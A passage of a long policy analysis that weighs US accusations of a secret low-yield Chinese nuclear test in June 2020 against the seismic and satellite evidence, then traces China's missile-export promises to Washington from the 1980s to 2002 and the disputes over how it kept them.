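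Rodgers and Bermudez are less satisfied. They argue that zero yield is more a political line than a technical one, because it is hard to say where brief fission ends and a self-sustaining reaction begins, and they want the five powers to negotiate a definition. A definition would help with borderline experiments, which might unintentionally release nuclear energy equivalent to a few grams or kilograms of TNT. It would help little with the explosion that Washington alleges, because a nuclear yield of several tonnes would exceed the limit under anyone's definition.

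### From concern to accusation

In its August 2019 compliance report, the State Department said China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". That wording could include subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows. The department did not conclude that China had broken its commitment.

The next accusation came in April 2020. Washington cited a high level of activity at Lop Nur and possible preparations to run the site all year, and said it was concerned that China was not following the standard that the United States, Britain and France observed, according to Shorouk News' *الصين ترفض اتهامات أمريكية لها بمواصلة الأنشطة في موقع تجارب أسلحة نووية*. It also accused China of blocking data meant for international monitors. But Washington had no direct evidence of a test, Interia's *Chiny przeprowadziły nielegalne próby broni atomowej?* noted at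 the time. Zhao Lijian, then a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the charges irresponsible and ill-intentioned.

The alleged explosion was two months later, on 22 June 2020, but the United States did not publicly accuse China of it until DiNanno's speech in Geneva in February 2026. DiNanno also said China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes, but he did not say it had carried any out. He added that China had used decoupling to hide its tests because it knew they violated its commitments. If he is right about what China knew, the two countries agree on what the promise means and disagree only about what happened.

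The timing of the charge gives some reason for caution, because a secret Chinese test would be convenient for an administration that wanted to test. In October 2025 Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this in his speech immediately before he accused China. Yeaw openly connected the two on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He said that equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard" and that Chinese and Russian conduct had set that standard (TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*). The charge could still be true, and the United States has carried out no known nuclear test since.

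### What is known about 22 June 2020

Yeaw's public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 signal at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The treaty network's station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, recorded it. At the Hudson Institute he said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion" and said the waves did not look like those from mining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Mines usually fire a series of charges in quick succession.

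Floyd's organisation made two statements that differ in emphasis. On 6 February, just after DiNanno's speech, Floyd said that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that these data alone were not enough to establish their cause with confidence. This later, more careful statement fits slightly less well with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, though only one of the two events need have been an explosion.

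NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently found the 9:18 signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look like this too, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could not fix the location precisely. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said the evidence was not "really strong" or conclusive.

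Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched public earthquake databases, which listed no event at the site on that day. Neither result does much to rule out a test. The databases had missed a signal that NORSAR and the treaty network later confirmed, and two images taken three months apart could easily miss work inside a tunnel or elsewhere on a very large site. Rodgers and Bermudez call their findings inconclusive. In *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an August 2026 analysis for the Berlin research institute SWP, Rombach and Wirth also treat the accusation as still needing confirmation.

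Satellite images from other years show Chinese activity at Lop Nur. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that China had enlarged its equipment areas and housing and dug at least one new tunnel. He takes the American claim seriously because of this construction and because secret intelligence may support it. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States has such intelligence. But a country conducting only subcritical experiments would also need tunnels, equipment and housing, as the United States does in Nevada.

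China also has a motive to test, because it has data from only 45 explosions and is designing new weapons for a growing arsenal. According to the National Academies, tests below 100 tonnes could help check a weapon's safety and develop simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve more advanced designs. The Pentagon suspects that China wants low-yield weapons.

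Rodgers and Bermudez suggest two less obvious possibilities. China may have set off an explosion in a cavity to learn what another country's hidden test would look like. If it used chemical explosives, as the United States does for the same purpose, it broke no promise. Or a safety test meant to produce no nuclear yield may have produced some by accident, as happened to the United States in 1957, when a test called Coulomb-C yielded 500 tonnes. A Chinese accident would still have violated the zero-yield standard, but it would be little evidence of Beijing's intentions.

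China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing, but Beijing has offered no data to support its denial. It could easily, for example, publish recordings from its own seismic stations nearest the Lop Nur test site. According to Yeaw, China has also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site in Nevada. If so, Beijing bears part of the blame for the uncertainty.

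### How large an explosion could it have been?

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with formulas that they have fitted to explosions of known size. Frode Ringdal and colleagues published a widely used one in 1992, for Soviet tests in the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan:

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} W$$

Here *m* is the magnitude and *W* is the yield in thousands of tonnes, for a device buried tightly in rock. With a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm of *W* is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. That makes *W* about 0.0054, or roughly 5 tonnes.

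The same faint signal could come from an explosion of 5 tonnes or from a much larger one that China muffled in a cavity. The true yield would be about 110 to 220 tonnes if the cavity weakened the signal by the factors of 20 to 40 that the National Academies expected in rock, and about 380 tonnes with the record factor of 70 for salt.

These figures are uncertain. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is easy to make with one distant station, changes the yield by a factor of 2.5, so the unmuffled explosion could have been anything from 2 to 14 tonnes. The formula also comes from explosions of thousands of tonnes and may not hold for one several hundred times smaller. If the 0.75 in the formula were 1 for small explosions, the estimate would be 20 tonnes. Dando gave Brumfiel a higher estimate than the formula's, saying that a nuclear explosion behind this signal would have been perhaps tens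 of tonnes, or from hundreds of tonnes up to 1,000 if decoupled.

American officials have since put the explosion at 10 tonnes. The formula gives a magnitude of 2.95 for a 10-tonne explosion in tight rock, which is close to the recorded 2.75. But a fully decoupled 10-tonne explosion in rock should have had a magnitude of 2 or less. So 10 tonnes may be only the apparent size, before correction for the cavity, or the cavity may have muffled very little. American analysts may also have used other evidence for their estimate. As it stands, the figure fits poorly with the claim that China hid the test by decoupling.

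Five tonnes of chemical explosive or a small earthquake would produce much the same signal, so this arithmetic doesn't show that there was a nuclear explosion. On the public evidence, an explosion seems somewhat more likely than an earthquake, given the wave pattern and the reported location. The claim that the explosion was nuclear depends on intelligence that Washington hasn't published.

### What Washington and Beijing did next

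On 1 May 2026, the United States joined Britain and France in proposing that the five nuclear powers discuss ways to detect tests of any yield, so that all of them keep to the zero-yield standard. But Yeaw has also argued that the United States would face an "intolerable disadvantage" if it observed a strict policy of "zero means zero" while its rivals carried out tests it could not detect, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026). At the United Nations on 8 October, he told diplomats that the treaty's monitoring could not verify zero yield. In announcing the event, the US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

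Yeaw is right that the network can't verify zero yield by itself, but that doesn't make the norm an illusion. The network would probably expose large tests, and no country but North Korea has openly conducted one this century. His argument could also lead to the testing he complains of. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has warned that any new test could set off others in response (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). China would gain more than the United States from a new round of testing because it has much less test data.

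American officials also pressed Chinese officials in private to answer the accusation of a test. They did so on the sidelines of larger gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report of 24 September. They also proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments, which would let Washington look for small tests without relying only on the treaty's network. The five nuclear powers met again in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of them has described the results.

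The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported that on 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off 16 tonnes of chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel. The agency wanted to get better at detecting decoupled, or muffled, explosions. It modelled the experiment, the second in a series that will last years, on the alleged Chinese test of 2020. The experiments may show what a muffled explosion of this size looks like on different instruments. If old recordings match, the results could strengthen the American case about the 2020 test. They should also make a future test harder to hide. The experiments also suggest that the US government doubts its present methods are good enough.

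The idea of site visits became public on 6 October, when CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. The report, carried by Scripps News as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, cited people familiar with the talks. One source said that the Chinese had raised the idea first. The talks had covered the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the United States was open to including test sites. Former American officials suspected that Beijing might only want to improve the mood before a summit.

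Beijing denied the story three days later. Asked whether the two countries had discussed visits and whether China was willing to hold them, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the reports did not match the facts (凤凰网's *中美是否将互访核设施？* (2026)). The same day, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had not proposed visits. Mao's answer leaves room for an informal conversation that Beijing doesn't want to call a proposal. But CNN's sources are anonymous, so it would be unwise to count the visits as a Chinese offer.

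When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the White House announced that the three countries would hold dialogues on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the leaders reached no concrete agreement on nuclear arms control.

China has opened its Lop Nur test site to Americans before. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes how Yang Fujia, a Chinese nuclear physicist who had visited Los Alamos in 1978, later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the test site. The visitors learned the geology and depth of the testing tunnels, information that later proved useful to the United States. A Chinese official could see the visits as a precedent for openness or as a warning that foreign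 visitors can gather useful intelligence.

A visit today would do more to deter future tests than to settle what happened in 2020. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months. Longer-lived traces would remain in the test cavity, but inspectors would have to find the right cavity and China would have to let them take samples. Permanent seismic stations near the site would be more useful than occasional visits, because China could not schedule its work around them.

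### A verdict for large tests and another for very small ones

China has kept its promise to stop the kind of large test that it carried out 45 times before August 1996, and outsiders would very probably have noticed if it hadn't. Decoupling doesn't change this much. In rock, a fully decoupled test of 1,000 tonnes would look like one of 25 to 50 tonnes. By the formula, its magnitude would be between about 3.2 and 3.5, considerably stronger than a signal that the station at Makanchi detected in 2020. Seismologists might have argued about the cause of one such signal, but a series of them from Lop Nur would have been hard to explain away. To decouple a test of ten or twenty thousand tonnes, China would also need to dig an enormous cavity, and satellites could photograph the large amount of rock it removed.

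The halt was also a sacrifice. China stopped after conducting less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States, and has since designed new warheads without openly testing any. It kept the halt for decades while the treaty remained out of force and Washington declined to ratify it. For large tests, this record is stronger than China's record of not using nuclear weapons, because China had a practical reason to break the promise in peacetime and a breach would have been visible.

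Public evidence cannot show whether China has conducted nuclear explosions with yields below a few hundred tonnes. The American charge is specific and may be true. If it is, China broke its promise as Beijing itself has described it. But the published data don't establish that the event of June 2020 was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one, and China has given outsiders no way to rule that out. There is even less evidence for the years before 2020, since a test of a few tonnes could have taken place without anyone looking for it.

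## Missile-export assurances of the 1990s and the transfers that followed

Several times between 1988 and 2000, Washington lifted sanctions or opened up trade in return for a promise from Beijing about missile exports, then accused Chinese companies of shipping goods that the promise seemed to rule out. Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), traces the bargaining through interviews with officials on both sides.

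A missile sale is easier to detect than a nuclear explosion with a yield of a few tonnes. The seller has to ship the missiles, the buyer has to store them and train crews, and satellites can watch ports and air bases. Machine tools and special steel meant for missiles are much harder to identify, because ordinary factories use them too.

### What the MTCR covers

The MTCR was founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its threshold was a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, explains that 300 kilometres was the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile. The payload figure reflected intelligence agencies' view that a country's first nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kilograms.

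Members divide the goods they control into two categories. Category I consists mainly of complete missiles that meet this threshold, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all requests for them. Category II consists mainly of parts, materials and technology for making such missiles, including propellant, motor casings, nozzles and navigation equipment. Members may sell these but are supposed to check how the buyer will use them. In 1993 members extended the rules to any missile, whatever its range or payload, that a buyer intends to arm with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

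The MTCR has no penalties of its own, but since 1990 American law has required the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly sell controlled missile goods to countries outside the regime. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest. Penalties are heavier for Category I sales, so the penalties for shipments to Pakistan depended largely on whether they contained complete missiles or only parts.

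Beijing never accepted the reasoning behind the MTCR. Chinese officials complained that Western countries had written the rules without China. They saw missiles as ordinary weapons, less useful for delivering a warhead than strike aircraft, which the United States sold around the world and the MTCR does not cover. They also pointed out that the United States supplied Trident missiles to Britain. Wolfsthal, then an analyst at the Arms Control Association, replied that other countries had joined and obeyed the rules without helping to write them. But he agreed that Washington's readiness to sell advanced aircraft while criticising Chinese missile sales was "a clear double standard". The complaint helps to explain why China promised so little and so reluctantly, but it doesn't excuse breaking a promise.

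### Vague promises before 1991

The pattern began with the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that China sold to Iran during the Iran–Iraq war. Foreign minister Wu Xueqian denied the sales even after an American official, Michael Armacost, showed him satellite photographs of the missiles and a ship at a Chinese port, and of the same ship unloading in Iran. In November 1987 Wu privately promised "strict measures" to stop missiles reaching Iran. When another shipment arrived in December, Chinese officials told the Americans that it came under an old contract and that China would sign no new ones. Wu repeated his promise in public in March 1988, and Washington lifted the sanctions it had imposed in October.

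That same month, American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, with a range of 2,650 kilometres. In September 1988 defence secretary Frank Carlucci came back from Beijing saying that Deng Xiaoping had privately promised to sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Carlucci said he was "fully satisfied", though he had not asked what "intermediate-range" meant. He had told Deng that the United States would let China launch American satellites, a business worth $15–30 million a launch.

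The omission mattered because Chinese companies were already marketing two shorter-range missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. Syria had made a down payment on some M-9s, which could fly 600 kilometres. American diplomats spent the next two years trying to find out whether the promise covered either missile. In December 1989 the Chinese foreign ministry said that China had no plans to sell any "medium-range missile" to the Middle East, again without defining the term. President George H. W. Bush welcomed the statement and let three American satellites go to China for launch.

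China seems to have kept its promise about missiles like the DF-3, since Medeiros records no further sales of that kind in the 1990s. No one can know whether the promise covered smaller missiles, because the two sides never settled its terms.

### The 1991 sanctions and Baker's bargain

In mid-1990 American intelligence detected an M-11 training missile and a launcher in Pakistan, which suggested that Pakistan had a contract for operational missiles. But Richard Clarke, an American official, told Congress in April 1991 that Washington had been unable to document a complete sale. In May Chinese leaders admitted that they had sold Pakistan some "short-range tactical missiles", but said these fell below the MTCR's limits.

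The Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese companies in June 1991 for supplying M-11 technology. It also withheld high-speed computers and satellites from China. In November Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing, the first senior American to visit publicly since the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Deng and his foreign minister, Qian Qichen, wanted to end China's isolation and revive economic reform, so they had a strong reason to want the trip to succeed. Still, it nearly failed, and Baker was preparing to leave when Qian agreed to a text.

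The two governments then announced different promises. Baker said that China intended to observe the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters", and that the United States understood this to cover the M-9 and the M-11. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China "may consider observing" them. Many members of Congress would not accept another oral promise, so Bush asked Premier Li Peng for a letter when they met in New York. The letter, which is classified, arrived in February 1992. The United States waived the sanctions in March, and China publicly confirmed Baker's version.

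Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to both the M-9 and the M-11, but he was less sure later. In his memoirs he wrote that the Chinese had rejected the words "will observe" and insisted on "intends to observe", which he took as a hint that someone in China's defence industry might cheat. In 1998 he told Medeiros that the commitment clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11. Wolfsthal argues that Chinese officials knew how the Americans understood the deal. That is probably true, but it is compatible with Baker's later account, because the officials could have known the American reading and deliberately avoided agreeing to it.

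China kept its promise on the M-9. After the talks, it cancelled the Syrian contract, although it had already taken Syria's money. Because giving up the sale was costly, the cancellation is good evidence that the assurance affected what China did. It also shows that Beijing could stop a large missile deal when it wanted to.

### The M-11s in Pakistan

For most of 1992 China seems not to have acted on its M-11 contract with Pakistan. In September, Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for $5.8 billion. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified in 1998 that China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992.

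In August 1993, the Clinton administration found only that China had supplied M-11 components, but the CIA thought China had sent whole missiles. One explanation for the disagreement was that the missiles reportedly stayed in crates at Sargodha air base, so nobody could photograph them on their launchers. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002) records another explanation from critics in Congress, who said the administration avoided a finding on whole missiles by delaying, rewriting reports and demanding unusually strong proof.

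The evidence that China delivered complete missiles is strong by the standards of this subject. The Pentagon wrote in 1997 that Pakistan had acquired Chinese short-range ballistic missiles, and a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded in 1998 that China had transferred complete M-11s. The CIA and, belatedly, the State Department publicly reached the same conclusion. However, all four bodies relied on American intelligence, so their findings are not independent. Beijing denied the delivery.

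Even if all 34 missiles arrived, it is disputed whether China broke its word. China advertised the M-11 as able to carry 800 kilograms about 290 kilometres (Wolfsthal gives 280). Beijing held that the MTCR did not cover missiles with a range below 300 kilometres, however heavy their payload. The United States replied that anyone could extend the M-11's range by fitting a lighter warhead.

The physics supports the American reply. A rocket's final speed depends on how much lighter it becomes as it burns fuel:

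$$v = u \ln\left(\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here *v* is the speed when the fuel runs out, *u* is the exhaust speed, *m₀* is the mass at launch and *m₁* is the mass without fuel. The distance a short-range missile travels grows roughly with the square of *v*.

A hypothetical missile weighs 4,000 kilograms at launch and 1,600 without fuel, including an 800-kilogram warhead. The ratio of these masses is 2.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.92. A 500-kilogram warhead lowers the masses to 3,700 and 1,300 kilograms, which raises the ratio to about 2.85 and the logarithm to about 1.05. The missile is then about 14 per cent faster and flies about 30 per cent farther, so a range of 290 kilometres becomes nearly 380. These masses are not the M-11's, and the formula ignores air resistance and gravity during the burn. But the M-11 needed only another 10 or 20 kilometres to cross the threshold, and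 a warhead 300 kilograms lighter would easily provide them.

Beijing's reading therefore made little sense as a way of limiting nuclear-capable missiles, but it was a more plausible interpretation of what China had agreed to than it sounds. The MTCR text gave a range and a payload, China had avoided naming the M-11, and even Baker came to doubt that the deal included it. The 1992 deliveries were consistent with China's promise as Beijing read it, but not as Washington did.

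### A promise that depends on American conduct

Some Chinese officials also argued that if Washington could read the joint communiqué of August 1982 loosely, Beijing could do the same with the MTCR. This argument would have applied to a missile of any range. In the communiqué, the United States had said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and would gradually fall. The F-16 sale went far beyond those levels. More broadly, these officials held that China would respect American security concerns when the United States respected China's.

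American supporters of the sale answered that China had just agreed to buy 24 advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia, and that Taiwan's air force was ageing. They also argued that the 1982 limits had always depended on China's peaceful approach to Taiwan. Medeiros and Wolfsthal were both unconvinced and conclude that the sale went against the communiqué. But no published version of China's missile promise mentions Taiwan. An unwritten condition is hard for the other side to meet, and American missile negotiators weren't even cleared to discuss arms sales to Taiwan.

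Medeiros thinks China probably shipped the M-11s in retaliation for the F-16s, while Wolfsthal says only that it may have. The timing and the pause in deliveries before September both fit that explanation. But the contract was older than the F-16 decision, and China might have shipped the missiles eventually anyway.

Beijing also treated the promise as conditional on relief from sanctions. When Washington sanctioned Chinese entities again in August 1993, a senior Chinese diplomat said that China had made its promise in return for the lifting of the 1991 sanctions, and that the new ones left it no alternative "but to reconsider its commitment to the MTCR". His claim had some basis, because Baker had openly described the deal as an exchange. Washington replied that the law required sanctions once officials had found a prohibited transfer. If China's own shipment had broken the promise, the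 resulting sanctions could hardly release China from it.

### How the 1994 statement closed the range gap

Within about a month of imposing the sanctions, the United States offered to waive them if China made a firmer commitment, but China did not respond. The administration then approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted some communications satellites from the sanctions. China agreed to resume talks in January 1994, but they made little progress until June, when President Clinton stopped making China's normal trade terms depend on human rights. China proposed its own deal that autumn.

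In the joint statement of 4 October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The two governments defined the phrase by the energy the missile could generate, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertised combination of range and payload". Under this test, an M-11 sold with an 800-kilogram warhead is judged by how far it could carry 500 kilograms. China's ban was slightly stricter than the MTCR, which leaves members some discretion over complete missiles. In return for the promise, the United States waived its 1993 sanctions.

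China still didn't name the M-11. Wolfsthal noted at the time that Chinese officials had never admitted that the new test covered it, and some American officials privately feared that this would cause trouble. It did in 2000, when Chinese diplomats defended missile aid to Pakistan by saying that it went to missiles that could not carry nuclear weapons, such as the M-11.

Even so, the new wording seems to have worked for complete missiles. Medeiros, whose account ends in early 2002, writes that China stopped exporting them after making this promise. We can be reasonably confident that China kept this part of the promise in those years, because American intelligence was watching Pakistan and Iran closely and had already detected one delivery of complete missiles.

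### From missiles to the means of making them

The 1994 ban did not mention parts or factories. Chinese technicians went to Pakistan that year to check the M-11s and train their crews. According to leaked American intelligence that Kan cites, China also supplied blueprints and equipment for a missile plant near Rawalpindi, where construction began in 1995. A 1997 Pentagon report confirmed that the plant existed. Analysts disagreed about whether it would build whole copies of the M-11 or only major components.

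When American officials complained in 1995, vice foreign minister Liu Huaqiu's delegation told them for the first time that China's promise to follow the "guidelines and parameters" did not cover the annex, the list of controlled parts and materials. The delegation also repeated that China had never accepted the members' 1993 revision.

The United States replied that a country can't sensibly follow an export policy without the list of goods it covers. But the State Department gave conflicting accounts of whether China had accepted the annex, and Baker's formula had not mentioned it. Baker did say that the rules would apply to "missiles and related technology", but that was his own interpretation. On the 1993 revision, Beijing had the better case, because a government that promises to follow a group's rules doesn't automatically accept later changes, especially when it has no vote on them.

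China's missile-component sales in the mid-1990s broke its promise as the United States understood it, but not as China did. China's interpretation was convenient, and China offered it only when it needed it. Washington could have prevented the dispute in 1991 by having the promise explicitly mention the annex to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which lists the controlled items, including components.

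The aid to Iran shows that a state can also interpret a promise item by item. China supplied machine tools, special steel, gyroscopes and test equipment for the 8610, a missile whose 180-kilometre range is well under the MTCR's threshold. Much of the same equipment could help Iran build its longer-range Shahab-3. A seller that judges each item by its declared purpose can approve nearly all of this, but American officials judged the items by the most dangerous missile they might help to build. Outsiders often cannot tell where a component such as a gyroscope ended up.

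American intelligence about cargoes could be wrong, too. In July 1993 the CIA reported that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Jiang Zemin, China's president, personally assured the American ambassador that it was not, but the United States insisted on an inspection. The ship spent about three weeks at sea before American, Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched its cargo in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. This was a rare case in which an inspection settled the matter. The United States never apologised, and Chinese officials still cited the case years afterwards. It is a fair reason for caution about later accusations that rest on intelligence alone.

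### The summit promises of 1997 and 1998

Two presidential summits produced further promises. In 1997 China agreed to stop selling Iran its C-801 and C-802 anti-ship missiles, although their range was too short for the MTCR to cover them and the Chinese armed forces and defence industry objected to the halt. China had delivered about 150 of the 400 missiles Iran had ordered. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan 2002) counts the halt in C-802 deliveries among China's real concessions. Like the cancelled Syrian contract, it involved a named product and a known buyer, so a breach would have been fairly easy to spot.

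In June 1998 China and the United States jointly promised to prevent exports of equipment, materials or technology that could "in any way assist" Indian or Pakistani ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons. This wording covered the missile parts that Beijing had excluded in 1995. Clinton said publicly in China that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, two Chinas, or Taiwan's membership of organisations whose members must be states.

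Gary Samore, then on Clinton's National Security Council staff, said that within months Chinese companies began to "ramp up" their help to Pakistan. Relations worsened further in May 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and Beijing suspended arms control talks. The CIA reported that the aid continued through 2000 and included help with the Shaheen-2, a two-stage missile with a much longer range than the M-11.

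The Shaheen-2 can carry nuclear weapons, so it isn't covered by Beijing's argument that it was helping only with missiles that couldn't. If the CIA was right that Chinese companies helped with the Shaheen-2, China broke its 1998 promise even as Beijing interpreted it, unless the companies acted against the government's wishes. The CIA published its conclusions without the evidence, so outsiders cannot be certain. But it reported the help repeatedly, even while the White House was trying to improve relations with China, which makes the reports more credible.

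### The pledge of November 2000

By 2000 Washington could bargain with the threat of a large penalty. The US government was close to formally finding that China had transferred complete M-11 missiles, and in 1998 Congress had moved satellites to a list of goods that the heavier sanctions would block. China also wanted a good start with whoever won that year's US presidential election.

On 21 November 2000, the Chinese foreign ministry declared that China had "no intention of assisting, in any way, any country" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these by the MTCR's thresholds of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range. It also promised to publish a list of missile-related goods requiring export licences, and to be careful even with goods not on the list. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000)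 reported that Washington, on the same day, waived sanctions on China for its past help to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing satellite licences. Washington still sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers.

The new pledge ruled out most of Beijing's earlier interpretations. It covered all countries, all kinds of help and, through its range and payload figures, the M-11. Its main weakness was the phrase "no intention", which did not clearly commit the government to stopping companies from providing help. The 1998 text, in which China undertook to "prevent" exports, was stronger on this point, though it covered only India and Pakistan. American officials were openly cautious, and one told Scoblic that the proof would be in how China implemented the pledge.

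In August 2001 the *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of parts for its Shaheen missiles early that year. On 1 September the State Department sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying Category II missile technology, and stopped new satellite exports to China. A department official later called Chinese transfers "inconsistent" with the November 2000 agreement. The evidence is a leak, a formal finding and later CIA reports, all of which may come from the same intelligence.

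Beijing called the accusation groundless after what it described as in-depth investigations. In talks that year it also argued that the pledge did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. These defences are hard to reconcile, because China would not have needed an exemption if it had shipped nothing. The Bush administration rejected the exemption and required China to drop the claim before it would lift the sanctions. The published pledge does not exclude old contracts, and the phrase "in any way" is difficult to reconcile with such an exclusion. An exemption would also have greatly weakened the pledge. For example, China reportedly built the plant near Rawalpindi under a contract that was already ten years old.

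If the shipments came under old contracts, this is formally another case of China keeping a promise as Beijing read it but not as Washington did. That judgment is generous, because Beijing had a plausible textual basis for its argument about the M-11 but only past practice to support its argument about old contracts. It had followed that practice since the Silkworm shipment of December 1987, and the Americans had never written a clause to exclude it.

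China kept its promise to publish export controls, but took 21 months. It issued the regulations and a control list modelled on the MTCR's on 25 August 2002, two months before Jiang was due to visit President George W. Bush in Texas. The regulations put parts and materials under Chinese law, which made the old argument about the annex much harder to use. Anyone could check this part of the promise by reading the regulations, but could not tell from the text whether officials would enforce them.

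### Did the companies act without the state?

Chinese officials often blamed exporters for missile sales. That explanation was believable in the 1980s and early 1990s, when Beijing had cut defence spending and told arms factories to support themselves. The M-9 began as a commercial project for export, and its makers took the "M" from the English word "missile". Several trading companies competed for customers and tried to avoid the agencies that were supposed to supervise them. Some had bosses whom few officials would have wanted to challenge, such as Deng's son-in-law, who ran Poly Technologies, the army company that sold the DF-3s. China had no high-level body to review arms exports until September 1989.

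Weak government control over exporters doesn't explain the transfers of complete missiles. Zhao Ziyang, the Communist Party's general secretary, personally approved the DF-3 sale, which reportedly earned about $3 billion. The government was also able to cancel the Syrian contract, so it is hard to believe that 34 missiles could have left for Pakistan against its wishes.

Weak government control over companies is sometimes a plausible explanation for transfers of missile parts. Yuan lists it as one cause of the gap between China's words and its conduct, but he also thinks Beijing may sometimes have chosen not to enforce its own rules, to keep leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan and missile defence. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Washington responded by sanctioning the companies and demanding export laws, so that Beijing would have fewer excuses. Once China had a licensing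 law, an unlicensed sale was a crime, and if the government didn't punish it, it was choosing to overlook it.

### What Washington bought with its sanctions

In 1992, 1994 and 2000 the United States gave up penalties for past transfers in return for a promise about future ones. A Chinese company could keep the money from a sale while its government used a new promise to escape the resulting sanctions and improve relations. This was a poor way to discourage sales, and American officials made matters worse by describing each promise as broader than it was, so Congress felt cheated when the next shipment came to light.

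The trades still led China to give up exporting complete missiles and accept a definition of restricted missiles that covered the M-11. China later promised to control exports of missile parts and wrote export controls into law. Medeiros credits American pressure with modest results, mostly at times when Chinese leaders wanted something from Washington. Economic offers worked less well as the dispute became more political. In 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support China's membership of the MTCR and allow more satellite launches, but Beijing declined.

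### After 2002

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it, because of doubts about how well it enforced its export controls. China remains outside, so it has no formal duty to the members and no say in their rules.

China's record on complete missiles may also have worsened since 2002. *Newsweek* reported in 2014 that Saudi Arabia had bought Chinese DF-21 ballistic missiles in 2007, after the CIA had concluded that they weren't built to carry nuclear warheads. The DF-21 can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, so the sale would have broken the terms of the 1994 ban. If the report is right, Washington knew about the sale and let it proceed, which would set a poor precedent for enforcing the ban.

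The United States has continued to accuse Chinese entities of supplying missile parts and technology. In September 2024 the State Department sanctioned a Beijing research institute, saying it had helped Pakistan obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned companies and individuals in China and Iran over shipments of sodium perchlorate for Iran's missile programme. Factories turn this chemical into ammonium perchlorate, a main ingredient of solid rocket fuel. The MTCR list names ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate, so an exporter who checks only the list could let such a shipment through.

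The two agencies named the companies and the goods but did not publish the intelligence behind their findings. Such announcements are reasonable evidence that missile-related goods are still leaving China, but weaker evidence that the government ordered the sales. Outsiders cannot tell from them whether Beijing is breaking its promise or failing to police its exporters. Large Chinese missile deals have become rare since the early 1990s, and the remaining trade is in goods for which a breach is hardest to prove.

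## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

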